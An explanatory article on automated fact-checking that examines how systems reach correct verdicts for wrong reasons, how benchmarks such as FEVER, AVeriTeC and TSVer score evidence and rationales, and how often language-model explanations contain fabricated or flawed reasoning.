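# Right verdicts for wrong reasons in automated fact-checking

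## How a correct verdict can rest on a wrong reason

Automated fact-checking uses software to check factual claims against evidence, work that can take a professional journalist several hours or even days per claim. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, and verifying each claim against that evidence. The evidence can be text, tables or images that the system is given or retrieves. Verification produces a verdict, which is a label such as "supported" or "refuted", and usually a rationale, which gives the system's reasons as free text, cited passages or both. Many papers call the rationale a justification or an explanation.

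The simplest label set has two labels, which Guo and colleagues prefer to call "supported" and "refuted" rather than "true" and "false", because most systems never assess whether the evidence is reliable and can establish only whether a claim agrees with it. Most benchmarks, the collections of claims on which researchers score systems, have more labels. FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from altered Wikipedia sentences, adds "not enough information". AVeriTeC, a set of 4,568 real claims that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) took from fact-checking organisations, has a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. This label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving things out. Journalists use finer scales. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses the six labels of the American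 site PolitiFact, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire".

Annotators assign each claim a correct label, called the gold label. Verdict accuracy is the share of claims for which the system's verdict matches the gold label, regardless of the system's rationale.

### Four combinations

In an invented example, the claim is "The Tarn Bridge opened before 1930." The evidence is two sentences from a local history, which say that work on the bridge began in 1926 and that it opened to traffic in May 1932. The gold label is "refuted".

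| | Right rationale | Wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | Refuted: it opened in May 1932. | Refuted: work on it began only in 1936. |
| **Wrong verdict** | Supported: it opened in May 1932. | Supported: work on it began in 1926. |

This section is about the top right cell, where the system has misread 1926 as 1936. A bridge begun in 1936 could not have opened before 1930, so the misreading leads the system to the gold label, and the benchmark gives it full credit.

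Systems do sometimes state the decisive fact and then output the opposite label, as in the bottom left cell. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) describes a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported". A validation rule found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". The final answer was wrong although the retrieval and reasoning were sound, so verdict accuracy can understate the quality of a system's reasoning as well as overstate it.

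### True, sufficient and faithful

A rationale can be wrong in several ways. Its statements may be false or may not match the evidence. They may be true but too weak to settle the claim. The rationale may also misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. Four rationales for the same correct verdict, "refuted", show how a rationale can be wrong in one of these ways but not another.

| Rationale | True and in the evidence? | Enough for "refuted"? | Faithful? |
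|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in May 1932", read from the page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It opened in May 1932", remembered from training, with the page cited afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Work on it began in 1926" | Yes | No | Depends on the model |
| "Work on it began only in 1936", an honest misreading | No | Only if it were true | Yes |

A rationale is correct if its statements are true, match the evidence and are enough to justify the verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a paper on misleading scientific claims, uses nearly the same criteria when a model's reasoning differs from an expert's. The reasoning should be grounded in the cited study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

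Sufficiency is the easiest of these to overlook, because an insufficient rationale can be entirely true. A bridge begun in 1926 may well have opened in 1929, but the start date doesn't establish when it opened. Some of Thorne and colleagues' annotators wanted to refute "Shakira is Canadian" with a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. The guidance was to answer "not enough information", since a person may hold two citizenships. Yet the same paper accepts "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as refuting the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The difference seems to be that an island cannot belong to two archipelagos, which is background knowledge missing from both sentences. How much background knowledge to allow is a judgement call, and it affects any count of insufficient rationales. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 annotated claims, only four had the wrong label, and most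 of the faulty annotations paired a right label with insufficient evidence.

Models also miss gaps in evidence. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, removed information from the evidence and tested whether three trained models could detect that too little remained. The models detected the gap in 63% of cases when the missing information was a date and in 21% when it was an adverbial modifier. A model that misses such a gap still gives a verdict, which may be right.

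*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The first two rationales in the table have identical wording, so no reader could tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the paper describes the model as "right for the wrong reason".

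Papers are hard to compare because they use the same terms differently. Some work on cited answers uses "faithfulness" to mean that the cited document supports the answer, which is a question of correctness. Wallat and colleagues require such support for faithfulness, so the honest misreading of 1926 would fail their definition but could meet Jacovi and Goldberg's. "Sufficiency" is also the name of a faithfulness test that gives a model only the parts of the input ranked most important and observes its output. Guo and colleagues consider a justification good if it is a readable and plausible account of the model's actual reasoning, whether or not the verdict is correct, so a false rationale could meet their standard.

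### How a verdict comes out right by luck

A system that does not understand a claim must still label it, and with few labels to choose from, it will often be right. Random answers score about 33% on FEVER's test set, which has equal numbers of its three labels. Guessing can score even higher when one label is more common than the others. Journalists tend to check claims that are false or misleading, so 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are labelled "refuted", and always answering "refuted" would score 62%. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave a small open model (nine billion parameters) retrieved web pages for two sets of 100 AVeriTeC claims. It got 50 and 39 verdicts right, while always answering "refuted" would have got 66 and 60.

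Stronger models can also lean toward rejecting claims. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models on claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. On the chart claims, GPT-5.4 rejected 92.5% of those it should have rejected but accepted only 55.9% of those it should have accepted. Some of its correct rejections presumably came more from this tendency to reject than from any flaw it found.

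The wording of a claim can also reveal the verdict. The phrase "right for the wrong reasons" came to this field from research on that problem. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, if true, makes another true. Verdict prediction is nearly the same task, with the evidence as the first sentence and the claim as the second. A model can learn, for example, to answer "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears, because contradictory pairs in the usual training sets often contain it.

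McCoy and colleagues focused on word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but a model may get this right only because every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". Their test set, HANS, contains thousands of pairs on which this rule or a narrower version of it fails. Four models that scored well on MNLI, a standard inference benchmark, mostly scored below 10% on those pairs, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The MNLI training data did little to discourage the overlap rule, since 2,158 examples agreed with it and 261 contradicted it.

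Those models date from 2019. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that large language models still did poorly on HANS without worked examples, but improved sharply with even one, and that larger models did better. Benchmarks still allow the shortcut, however. In *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, a word-overlap rule that looks only at surface text scores 71.8%. The rule scores 79.6%, above seven of the ten models listed, when it is given the symbols from which a program generated the test items. Rescoring the models on items where overlap cannot help showed that the shortcut had inflated the scores of the weaker models considerably and those of the strongest very little.

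The models tested on HANS did not write rationales. McCoy and colleagues inferred the rules they call "reasons" from a pattern in the models' errors. Their phrase "right for the wrong reasons" is therefore closer to faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, than to the correctness of a written rationale. Fact-checking papers use the phrase in both senses.

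A model that answers from memory can also reach a correct verdict by luck. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT, without a search tool, the claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. It answered "supported", which is the gold label, and attributed its figures to the US Department of Agriculture, which had made no such statement. The invented figure for vitamin A was 338%, three times the one in the claim, so the rationale would have fit the verdict poorly even if the source had existed.

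Real evidence can also mislead when it is about something else. If a second Tarn Bridge, for trains, opened in 1935, a page about it would yield the right verdict on the road bridge despite describing a different bridge. In their study of roles and model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues had two model roles propose quotations for or against a claim, a program confirm that each quotation existed, and a third role audit what it showed. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", they withheld the annotated evidence and supplied only passages written for other claims. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles quoted it as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the procedure certified "refuted", although the quotation had nothing to do with animals. Over 300 claims tested this way, the four set-ups gave a definite verdict on 21 to 43, and between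 63% and 81% of those verdicts matched the gold label. Pavlíček and colleagues caution that some of the passages may have been relevant to the claims, and the models' memory may account for other matches.

A system can also reject a false claim correctly after checking too little of it. Benchmark makers often make a claim false by altering its most prominent part, such as a number or a name, so a system that checks only that part will reach the right verdict. Liu and colleagues built claims in which the prominent part was correct and the error was elsewhere, often in how two pieces of evidence fit together. Every model was less accurate on these claims. On chart claims, Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. GPT-5.4 lost between 2 and 5.4 points across the three domains, and the smallest of those losses is within the sampling error of about three points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost little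 on two of the three domains, but Liu and colleagues attribute the Claude models' steadiness to a tendency to reject claims of every kind.

They read the drop as evidence that models check only the prominent part by default, which may be too strong. In a follow-up, the models did not consistently improve when given the relevant facts one by one, but they did improve when given an explanation of how the facts combined, so part of the difficulty is that the new claims require a harder inference. The drop also does not show how many of the earlier, correct rejections rested on a partial check.

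### Counting lucky verdicts

The effect of pure guessing is easy to work out. Suppose a system reasons soundly on 60 of 100 claims and guesses on the other 40, and that two labels are equally common. It guesses right on 20, so its verdict accuracy is 80%, and 20 of its 80 correct verdicts (25%) are luck. With four equally common labels it guesses right on only 10. Accuracy falls to 70%, and 10 of 70 correct verdicts (14%) are luck. In general, if *s* is the share of claims on which the system reasons soundly and *k* the number of equally common labels, then

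accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

lucky share of correct verdicts = (1 − *s*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)

The wrong-reason rate is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale is wrong or does not support the verdict. It equals the lucky share if every guess comes with a wrong rationale and every sound verdict with a right one. It is easily confused with the share of wrong rationales that come with a correct verdict, which has the same numerator but is divided by the number of wrong rationales instead of the number of correct verdicts.

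| Labels | Sound on | Accuracy | Wrong-reason rate | Wrong rationales with a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally common | 20 of 100 | 60% | 40 of 60 (67%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Two, equally common | 60 of 100 | 80% | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Two, equally common | 90 of 100 | 95% | 5 of 95 (5%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Four, equally common | 60 of 100 | 70% | 10 of 70 (14%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
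| Four, with 62% "refuted", which is also the answer when unsure | 60 of 100 | 85% | 25 of 85 (29%) | 25 of 40 (62%) |

As the system improves, the wrong-reason rate falls from 67% to 5%, while the last column stays at 50% because it depends only on how easy the labels are to guess. A study that collects flawed rationales and reports that half of them came with correct verdicts therefore gives almost no information about how often correct verdicts rest on wrong reasons. The bottom row, which assumes that the unsolved claims have the same mix of labels as the rest, shows that four labels in AVeriTeC's proportions are easier to guess than two balanced ones. Adding labels therefore does little to prevent lucky verdicts when one label dominates.

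Real errors can make a correct verdict more or less likely than chance would. A misreading can push a system towards the wrong label, which leaves fewer lucky verdicts, while a cue in the wording can push it towards the right one. A model may also guess the verdict correctly and then write a good rationale for it, and the wrong-reason rate doesn't count that lucky guess.

The rate of right verdicts without the right evidence depends on whether it is calculated over all claims or only over correct verdicts. FEVER's first baseline system gave the right verdict on 50.91% of claims. That figure fell to 31.87% when supported and refuted verdicts also needed the right evidence to count. The difference is 19% of all claims, or 37% of the correct verdicts.

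## What fact-checking benchmarks score

Some automated fact-checking benchmarks score only the verdict label. Others use an evidence-conditioned score, which credits a correct verdict only if the system also retrieved good enough evidence. Two recent benchmarks, AVerImaTeC and TSVer, also grade the written rationale but report that grade separately from the verdict score.

### The label alone

LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled in 2024 from nine existing datasets, scores only the system's verdict. Each item pairs a document with a claim, and the system answers whether the document supports the claim. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones.

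The amount of reasoning a benchmark score reflects depends on the items. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out its reasoning and a label for all 30,400 items in the benchmark's development set. They manually reviewed 1,000 items and identified six kinds of reasoning: direct extraction, in which the model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim; drawing out an implication; noticing that the document lacks the information; combining several passages; spotting that a claim is broader or narrower than the document; and checking a sequence of steps.

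Items in LLM-AggreFact mostly required direct extraction. Checking a sequence of steps was rare in every component dataset, and was most common in RAGTruth, where about 0.9% of items required it. The datasets otherwise differed widely. About half the items in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, required combining passages. Under 1% of its items required noticing missing information, compared with over 70% in FactCheck-GPT. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score on LLM-AggreFact mostly reflects the ability to find a relevant passage and judge whether it entails the claim.

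That is plausible, but the way they selected traces probably exaggerates it. They kept only the 24,100 traces whose label matched the benchmark's. The discarded 21% presumably include many of the harder items and some that the benchmark labels wrongly. The filter also keeps any trace that reaches the right label by bad reasoning. They did check 100 traces by hand, but they give no error rate for the sample. The paper's count for direct extraction, 27,988, is larger than the number of traces kept, so either some traces were counted more than once or the figure includes discarded ones.

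One of the paper's examples shows what a label-only score can miss. The claim is that water boils at 100°C, and the document gives the boiling point as 212°F. A specialised verifier with seven billion parameters rejected the claim. A one-billion-parameter model that Rao and Callison-Burch had trained on the traces correctly accepted it, which they present as a success for explicit reasoning. But the model's trace contradicts itself, because it first equates 100°C with 100°F and then converts 100°C to 212°F.

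### Exact evidence: FEVER and SciFact

The FEVER score requires the correct label and, for "supported" or "refuted" claims, every sentence of at least one gold evidence set. A gold evidence set is a group of sentences that annotators judged enough to settle the claim, and a claim may have several. Systems may submit only five sentences, so they cannot meet the evidence requirement by returning whole pages.

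A "not enough information" verdict needs no evidence, because there is none to match. On FEVER's balanced test set, a system that retrieved nothing and gave this verdict to every claim would score about 33%, slightly more than the first baseline.

SciFact, a set of scientific claims that Wadden and colleagues published in 2020, uses research paper abstracts as evidence. For each claim, a system picks out relevant abstracts, labels each as supporting or refuting the claim, and cites up to three sentences from each. Under the label-only measure, a prediction is correct if the abstract is relevant and the label is right. The label-plus-rationale measure also requires the cited sentences to include a complete gold rationale, a minimal group of sentences that justifies the label. Both measures are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's predictions that are correct)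 and recall (the share of gold abstracts that it labelled correctly). Unlike FEVER, SciFact gives no credit for abstaining.

Exact matching works for these two benchmarks because each has a fixed collection of documents. The same fact appears on many web pages in different wordings, so a benchmark that draws on the open web needs approximate matching.

### The AVeriTeC score, step by step

In AVeriTeC, the set of real claims from fact-checking organisations, the gold evidence for a claim is a short list of questions and answers, about 2.6 questions on average. One annotator wrote them with the help of the published fact-check. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and the question-answer pairs, then gave a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the makers dropped the claim if they still disagreed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed the scoring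 as follows:

1. The system submits a verdict and up to ten question-answer pairs.
2. A program compares each submitted pair with each gold pair using METEOR, a metric from machine translation that measures how many words two texts share, with some allowance for word stems and synonyms.
3. The program matches submitted pairs to gold pairs one to one, choosing the matching with the highest total. It divides that total by the number of gold pairs to get the evidence score.
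4. If the evidence score is at least 0.25, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong verdict earns 0. Below 0.25, the claim earns 0 whatever the verdict.

The AVeriTeC score is the average over all claims. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), a paper on one of the competing systems, describes the score as an estimate of "how often the whole fact-checking pipeline succeeds end to end".

Suppose a system checks ten claims, with these results:

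| | Evidence at or above the threshold | Evidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | 4 | 3 |
| **Wrong verdict** | 1 | 2 |

Seven of ten verdicts are right, so verdict accuracy is 0.7. Three of the seven rest on evidence that scores below the threshold, so the AVeriTeC score is 0.4. The wrong-reason rate may differ from three in seven (43%), because some of the three may rest on good evidence that differs from the annotators', and some of the four that passed may have a bad rationale.

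The gap can be large. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested ChatGPT without a search tool, it did fairly well on labels, with F1 scores of 0.71 on refuted claims and 0.62 on supported ones, but its AVeriTeC score was 0.10. This score depends heavily on the cutoff, since the same outputs would have scored 0.17 with a cutoff of 0.2 and 0.06 with a cutoff of 0.3.

### From shared words to atomic facts

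METEOR handles differences in wording badly. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator recorded that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries for alcohol consumption, and another recorded average consumption of 7.1 litres per person. Either could be a valid step towards the verdict, but they share few words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues concede that their method can penalise a system for using different but valid evidence. When two sets of annotators gathered evidence for the same 100 claims, the evidence score between them averaged only 0.22, below the 0.25 that a system needs. But the baseline system's low scores came from wrong evidence much more often than from equivalent evidence in different words.

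*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest in which every system ran on the same hidden test claims and participants rated samples of each other's evidence. Over 278 ratings, the evidence score had almost no correlation with how much of the gold evidence the raters thought a system had covered (0.005, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation). One piece of evidence contradicted the gold evidence and gave different numbers, but scored well because its wording was similar. Submitting each of the baseline's questions three times also raised its AVeriTeC score by half a point out of 100.

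The 2025 shared task replaced METEOR with a method from Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, splits the retrieved evidence and the gold evidence into atomic facts, each a single short statement. It then checks each fact from one side against the other side's text:

precision = retrieved facts that the gold evidence supports / all retrieved facts

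recall = gold facts that the retrieved evidence supports / all gold facts

The full Ev2R score averages the F1 of this precision and recall with the probability that a trained entailment model assigns to the gold label, given the claim and the retrieved evidence. Akhtar and colleagues added the probability because correct evidence may differ from the annotators'. They did not rely on it alone because entailment models can reach the right label through shortcuts such as word overlap.

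The second AVeriTeC shared task uses only the recall part of Ev2R and counts a verdict only if recall exceeds 0.5. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, explain that leaving out precision avoids penalising systems for extra background. But it also removes the part of Ev2R that could have credited an alternative path to the verdict.

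In the Tarn Bridge example, the gold evidence contains two facts, that work began in 1926 and that the bridge opened in May 1932. If a system retrieves the opening date along with the bridge's length and the name of its engineer, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The system gets no credit for answering "refuted: it opened in May 1932", although the verdict is right and the opening date alone is enough to justify it.

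Ev2R still agrees with people better than the old method did. On the 278 ratings from 2024, its correlation with rated coverage was 0.32 with GPT-4o as the judge. METEOR without the one-to-one matching reached 0.23, so word overlap may not have been the only cause of the old score's failure. The choice of judge also matters. Akhtar and colleagues correlated Ev2R scores with whether raters reached the same verdict from the retrieved evidence as from the gold evidence. The correlation was 0.50 with GPT-4o but 0.13 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, which seems inconsistent with the paper's view that the judge has only a limited effect.

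Another test altered the evidence, with GPT-4o as the judge. Adding redundant sentences lowered METEOR by 26% and Ev2R recall by only 0.1%. Removing a significant part of the evidence, which should lower the score on a good metric, cut recall by about 60%. Replacing words with synonyms, which should not affect the score, lowered recall by 11%, slightly more than it lowered METEOR.

In the 2025 shared task, the automatic score's correlation with human judgments across 198 new ratings was 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance to the claim. That is probably enough to rank systems roughly, and the human ratings did put the teams in a similar order, but it is weak grounds for deciding whether a single verdict deserves credit. The raters found 79% of the evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, yet judged that 41% covered little or none of the gold evidence. Some of that 41% must be relevant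 evidence that differs from the gold evidence, and a recall threshold gives no credit for it even when it settles the claim.

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reprints the organisers' scores for the 2025 submissions under both Ev2R and METEOR, which were applied to the same verdicts and evidence. Ullrich and Drchal's system won with 0.33 under Ev2R and would have scored 0.41 under METEOR. The baseline scored 0.50 under METEOR, the highest of the seven systems listed, but 0.20 under Ev2R, which tied for the lowest.

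### Conditioned scores and plain accuracy

The third contest, in 2026, used AVerImaTeC, a set of 1,297 real claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended Ev2R to images. If the text of a submitted piece of evidence matches the gold text, a model also rates the similarity of their images from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match. The recall threshold is 0.3, lower than in 2025.

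The table gives each contest's conditioned scores. The last column shows the plain verdict accuracy of a system that answered "refuted" to every test claim without looking at evidence.

| Contest | Evidence threshold | First | Second | Third | Baseline | Always "refuted", plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | METEOR, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | Ev2R recall, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
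| AVerImaTeC 2026 | Ev2R recall, 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

The rows are not comparable. Besides the change of method, the 2025 rules allowed only open models that ran on a single graphics processor and took no more than a minute per claim on average. In 2024, some of the documents supplied to teams were published fact-checks of the claims being tested, which may have raised some of that year's scores. The organisers discovered these documents during the contest and later removed them.

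The results tables in the three overviews omit the winners' plain accuracy, which would be the natural comparison. They list the conditioned score beside scores for questions and evidence. The conditioned score is only a lower bound on plain accuracy, so the 2025 winner got at least 33% of its verdicts right and may have got twice as many. The two measures are also easy to confuse. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026), which describes the third-placed system of 2026, reports conditioned scores in a column headed "Verdict Accuracy", as a footnote explains, so the system's 0.35 does not mean that it got 65% of its verdicts wrong.

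HerO 2, which came second in 2025, has both kinds of score, though on different claims. Its conditioned score was 0.271 on the test set. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a plain verdict accuracy of 0.692 on the development set, where always answering "refuted" would get 0.61. The difference of 0.42 probably overstates the effect of the evidence threshold, because the test claims seem to have been harder. The winning system's conditioned score was 0.42 on the development set and 0.33 on the test set. Even so, a large share of HerO 2's correct verdicts probably came with evidence that would not have met the threshold.

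Because of the evidence threshold, a system that always answers "refuted" and retrieves nothing scores zero in these contests. But label imbalance still matters once a system has found good evidence. Ullrich and Drchal, whose system took part in 2026, call the AVerImaTeC score problematic for judging systems meant for real use, because refuted claims make up 95% of the training set and 78% of the test set.

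### What good evidence leaves open

A system can retrieve all the evidence the annotators found and still reason badly about it. Suppose it correctly submits both facts about the Tarn Bridge, then explains that the claim is false because work began only in 1936. It still gets full credit, because its recall is 1, its verdict is right, and the conditioned score doesn't depend on the explanation. The score also doesn't show whether the verdict came from the evidence or from parametric knowledge, which is what the model remembers from training.

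The human ratings suggest that systems often give verdicts their evidence does not support. Before rating a system's evidence, participants gave their own verdict from that evidence alone. When they judged the evidence insufficient, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted" in 72% of cases in 2024 and 70% in 2025. Some of these verdicts presumably matched the gold label, through memory or luck, but the overviews do not include a count.

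The submitted evidence may not match its source. In AVeriTeC, a system writes its own answers and attaches a web address to each, but scoring only compares the answers with the gold answers and doesn't check the cited pages. After the 2024 contest, the organisers, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, used an entailment model to test whether the submitted answers followed from the cited pages. For each of the top four systems, they then read 20 answers that the model had not found to be supported. The pages supported all 20 of the winner's answers, and 19, 17 and 12 of those from the next three systems. The entailment model was therefore far too strict, but eight of the 20 answers from the fourth-placed system were unsupported.

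Cao and colleagues used the dates of claims to test whether systems relied on memory rather than evidence. The winning system in the 2026 contest used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended in January 2025, so the model could not have seen fact-checks of later claims. If the system had relied on memory, it should have done worse on those claims, but it scored 0.73 on them and 0.53 on earlier ones. Most other teams also did better on the later claims, which Cao and colleagues attribute to evidence about recent events being easier to find. Only 22 test claims dated from after the cutoff, so each one moved the score by about 0.045. The comparison shows no sign of reliance on memory, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

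### Scoring the written rationale

The original AVeriTeC benchmark graded written justifications. It used METEOR to compare them with the annotators' justifications, and gave a justification zero when the evidence score fell below a threshold. The 2024 contest dropped the requirement to write a justification, and the 2025 contest asked only for evidence and a verdict.

AVerImaTeC brought back justifications, in which each system explains how its verdict follows from the evidence. An LLM judge uses Ev2R to compare each explanation with one written by a person. Cao and colleagues report the justification score for reference, and it does not affect the ranking. The top two teams had conditioned scores of 0.5455 and 0.5369, a difference of three claims out of 352, but their justification scores were 0.56 and 0.43. Ranking by justification score would have kept the top five teams in the same order,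 with a much larger gap between first and second.

These grades may be unreliable, because the same method had trouble scoring evidence. Across 100 claims, two people rating the same evidence agreed moderately well on coverage (a correlation of 0.50), but the automatic score agreed less well with human ratings (0.31). For the winning team's evidence, the correlation between the automatic score and human ratings was only 0.06. That team submitted only text, which raters often found sufficient but which received lower automatic scores wherever the gold evidence included an image. Justifications are text, so this fault may matter less for them.

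*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) scores verdicts and justifications separately and does not combine the scores. It contains 304 real claims that a system must check against time series, such as a country's yearly emissions. Strong and Vlachos set aside 24 claims for development and tested seven models on the rest. The table shows five of the models, with every score out of 100.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Justification, Ev2R | Justification, METEOR |
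|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6 | 47.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9 | 46.5 | 26.1 |
| Mistral Large | 62.1 | 40.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.4 | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

The top three models are within four claims of one another on verdicts. Mistral Large scores well below the other two on justifications, and also below Llama 3.3 70B, which it beats by almost seven points on verdicts. Verdict accuracy alone would not show this difference. METEOR is not a reliable alternative, since it ranks GPT-5.2 below Llama 3.1 8B, which failed on 42.5% of the claims because the data exceeded its input limit. Strong and Vlachos take this as a reason to prefer Ev2R. Their judge is a Gemini model, which could favour the system at the top of the table.

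Both benchmarks publish averages over all claims, which don't show how often a correct verdict came with a bad justification. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have scored 47.4 by writing good justifications for its correct verdicts and poor ones for the rest, or by writing mediocre justifications throughout. Each claim has both a verdict and a justification score, so cross-tabulating the two would help distinguish these cases. Some valid justifications would still count as bad, because Ev2R compares each one with a single reference and a sound argument may use different facts.

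## Human annotation of model rationales

A person who reads a rationale alongside the evidence can mark it right or wrong separately from the verdict. In an early test of their multi-role procedure, Pavlíček and colleagues read the reasoning for the three claims on which it had replaced a single model's wrong verdict with a right one, and found that the reasoning did not hold up for two of them. In their later, larger experiment, 77% to 81% of the verdicts that the procedure certified were correct, which they call an upper bound on the share that its findings justify.

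### Flawed explanations of Chinese news claims

Three claims are too few to give a rate. For *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 Chinese news claims, roughly half of them false, and had eleven models explain their verdicts on 2,000 randomly chosen claims each. Each model received a claim and its date but no evidence, so its explanations came entirely from what it had learned in training. It wrote five factual statements as reasons and then answered "rumour" or "non-rumour".

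Ten master's students in computer science, all fluent in Chinese, compared the 22,000 explanations with the gold evidence. They found 4,891 flawed and used a decision tree to sort these into seven categories. Two students labelled each explanation independently, and a third helped to settle large differences. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper is unclear about whether the 0.76 covers the decision that an explanation was flawed or only the choice of category.

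| Category | What the explanation does | With a correct verdict | With a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction inconsistency | Departs from the task | 0 | 5 |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradicts itself | 72 | 242 |
| Context inconsistency | Misreads or contradicts the claim | 68 | 294 |
| Factual fabrication | Invents facts or sources | 132 | 1,571 |
| Factual inconsistency | Gets real facts wrong | 71 | 1,269 |
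| Overgeneralised reasoning | Speculates from broad or superficial grounds | 58 | 658 |
| Under-informativeness | Is too cautious to be useful | 27 | 424 |
| **Total** | | **428** | **4,463** |

Guo, Yang and colleagues call the first three categories "faithfulness hallucination", meaning that the explanation is inconsistent with the user's input or with itself. This is different from misrepresenting how the model reached its verdict.

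Fabrication was the most common flaw in both columns. In one case a model confirmed a false story that a butcher in Jilin had killed 12 people over a land dispute. It cited a police report, but the police had found that no such case occurred. A model that invents official confirmation for whatever it reads will be right whenever the claim is true, which may explain many of the 132 fabrications with correct verdicts. A follow-up with GPT-4o supports this explanation. Guo, Yang and colleagues took 200 claims that had led it to fabricate and reworded them to deny the event. In 57% of cases the explanation changed to agree with the new wording. When they rephrased the claims as questions, only 14% of the answers contained fabrications.

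Logical slips were the flaws most likely to accompany a correct verdict. About 23% of them did, compared with 8% of fabrications and 5% of factual inconsistencies. This makes sense because a model that contradicts itself often has the relevant facts. One explanation correctly stated that Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, then counted this as eight years.

Some of the 428 explanations may contain nothing false. In the example of under-informativeness, a model rejected the claim that moderate mahjong playing can prevent dementia, on the grounds that the World Health Organization had not announced it. That reason may be true, but it is too weak to settle the claim. Excluding the two categories for weak reasoning leaves 343 explanations.

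### What the 8.8% measures

Of the 4,891 flawed explanations, 428 (8.8%) accompanied correct verdicts. One sentence in the paper presents this figure as the wrong-reason rate, meaning the share of all correct verdicts that had flawed explanations: "only 8.8% of the results leading to correct conclusions exhibited such flaws". The same passage gives 91.2% as the rate of flawed explanations among wrong verdicts. Both figures are actually shares of the same 4,891 flawed explanations, so they add up to 100%.

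The paper doesn't state how many of the 22,000 verdicts were correct, so the wrong-reason rate has to be an estimate. The closed models in the study averaged about 73% accuracy on claims newer than their training data. If that also holds for the explained claims, then

correct verdicts ≈ 0.73 × 22,000 = 16,060

wrong-reason rate ≈ 428 / 16,060 ≈ 2.7%

The result changes little with the assumed accuracy. The rate would be 3.0% at 65% accuracy and 2.4% at 79.7%, the highest accuracy possible given that at least 4,463 verdicts were wrong.

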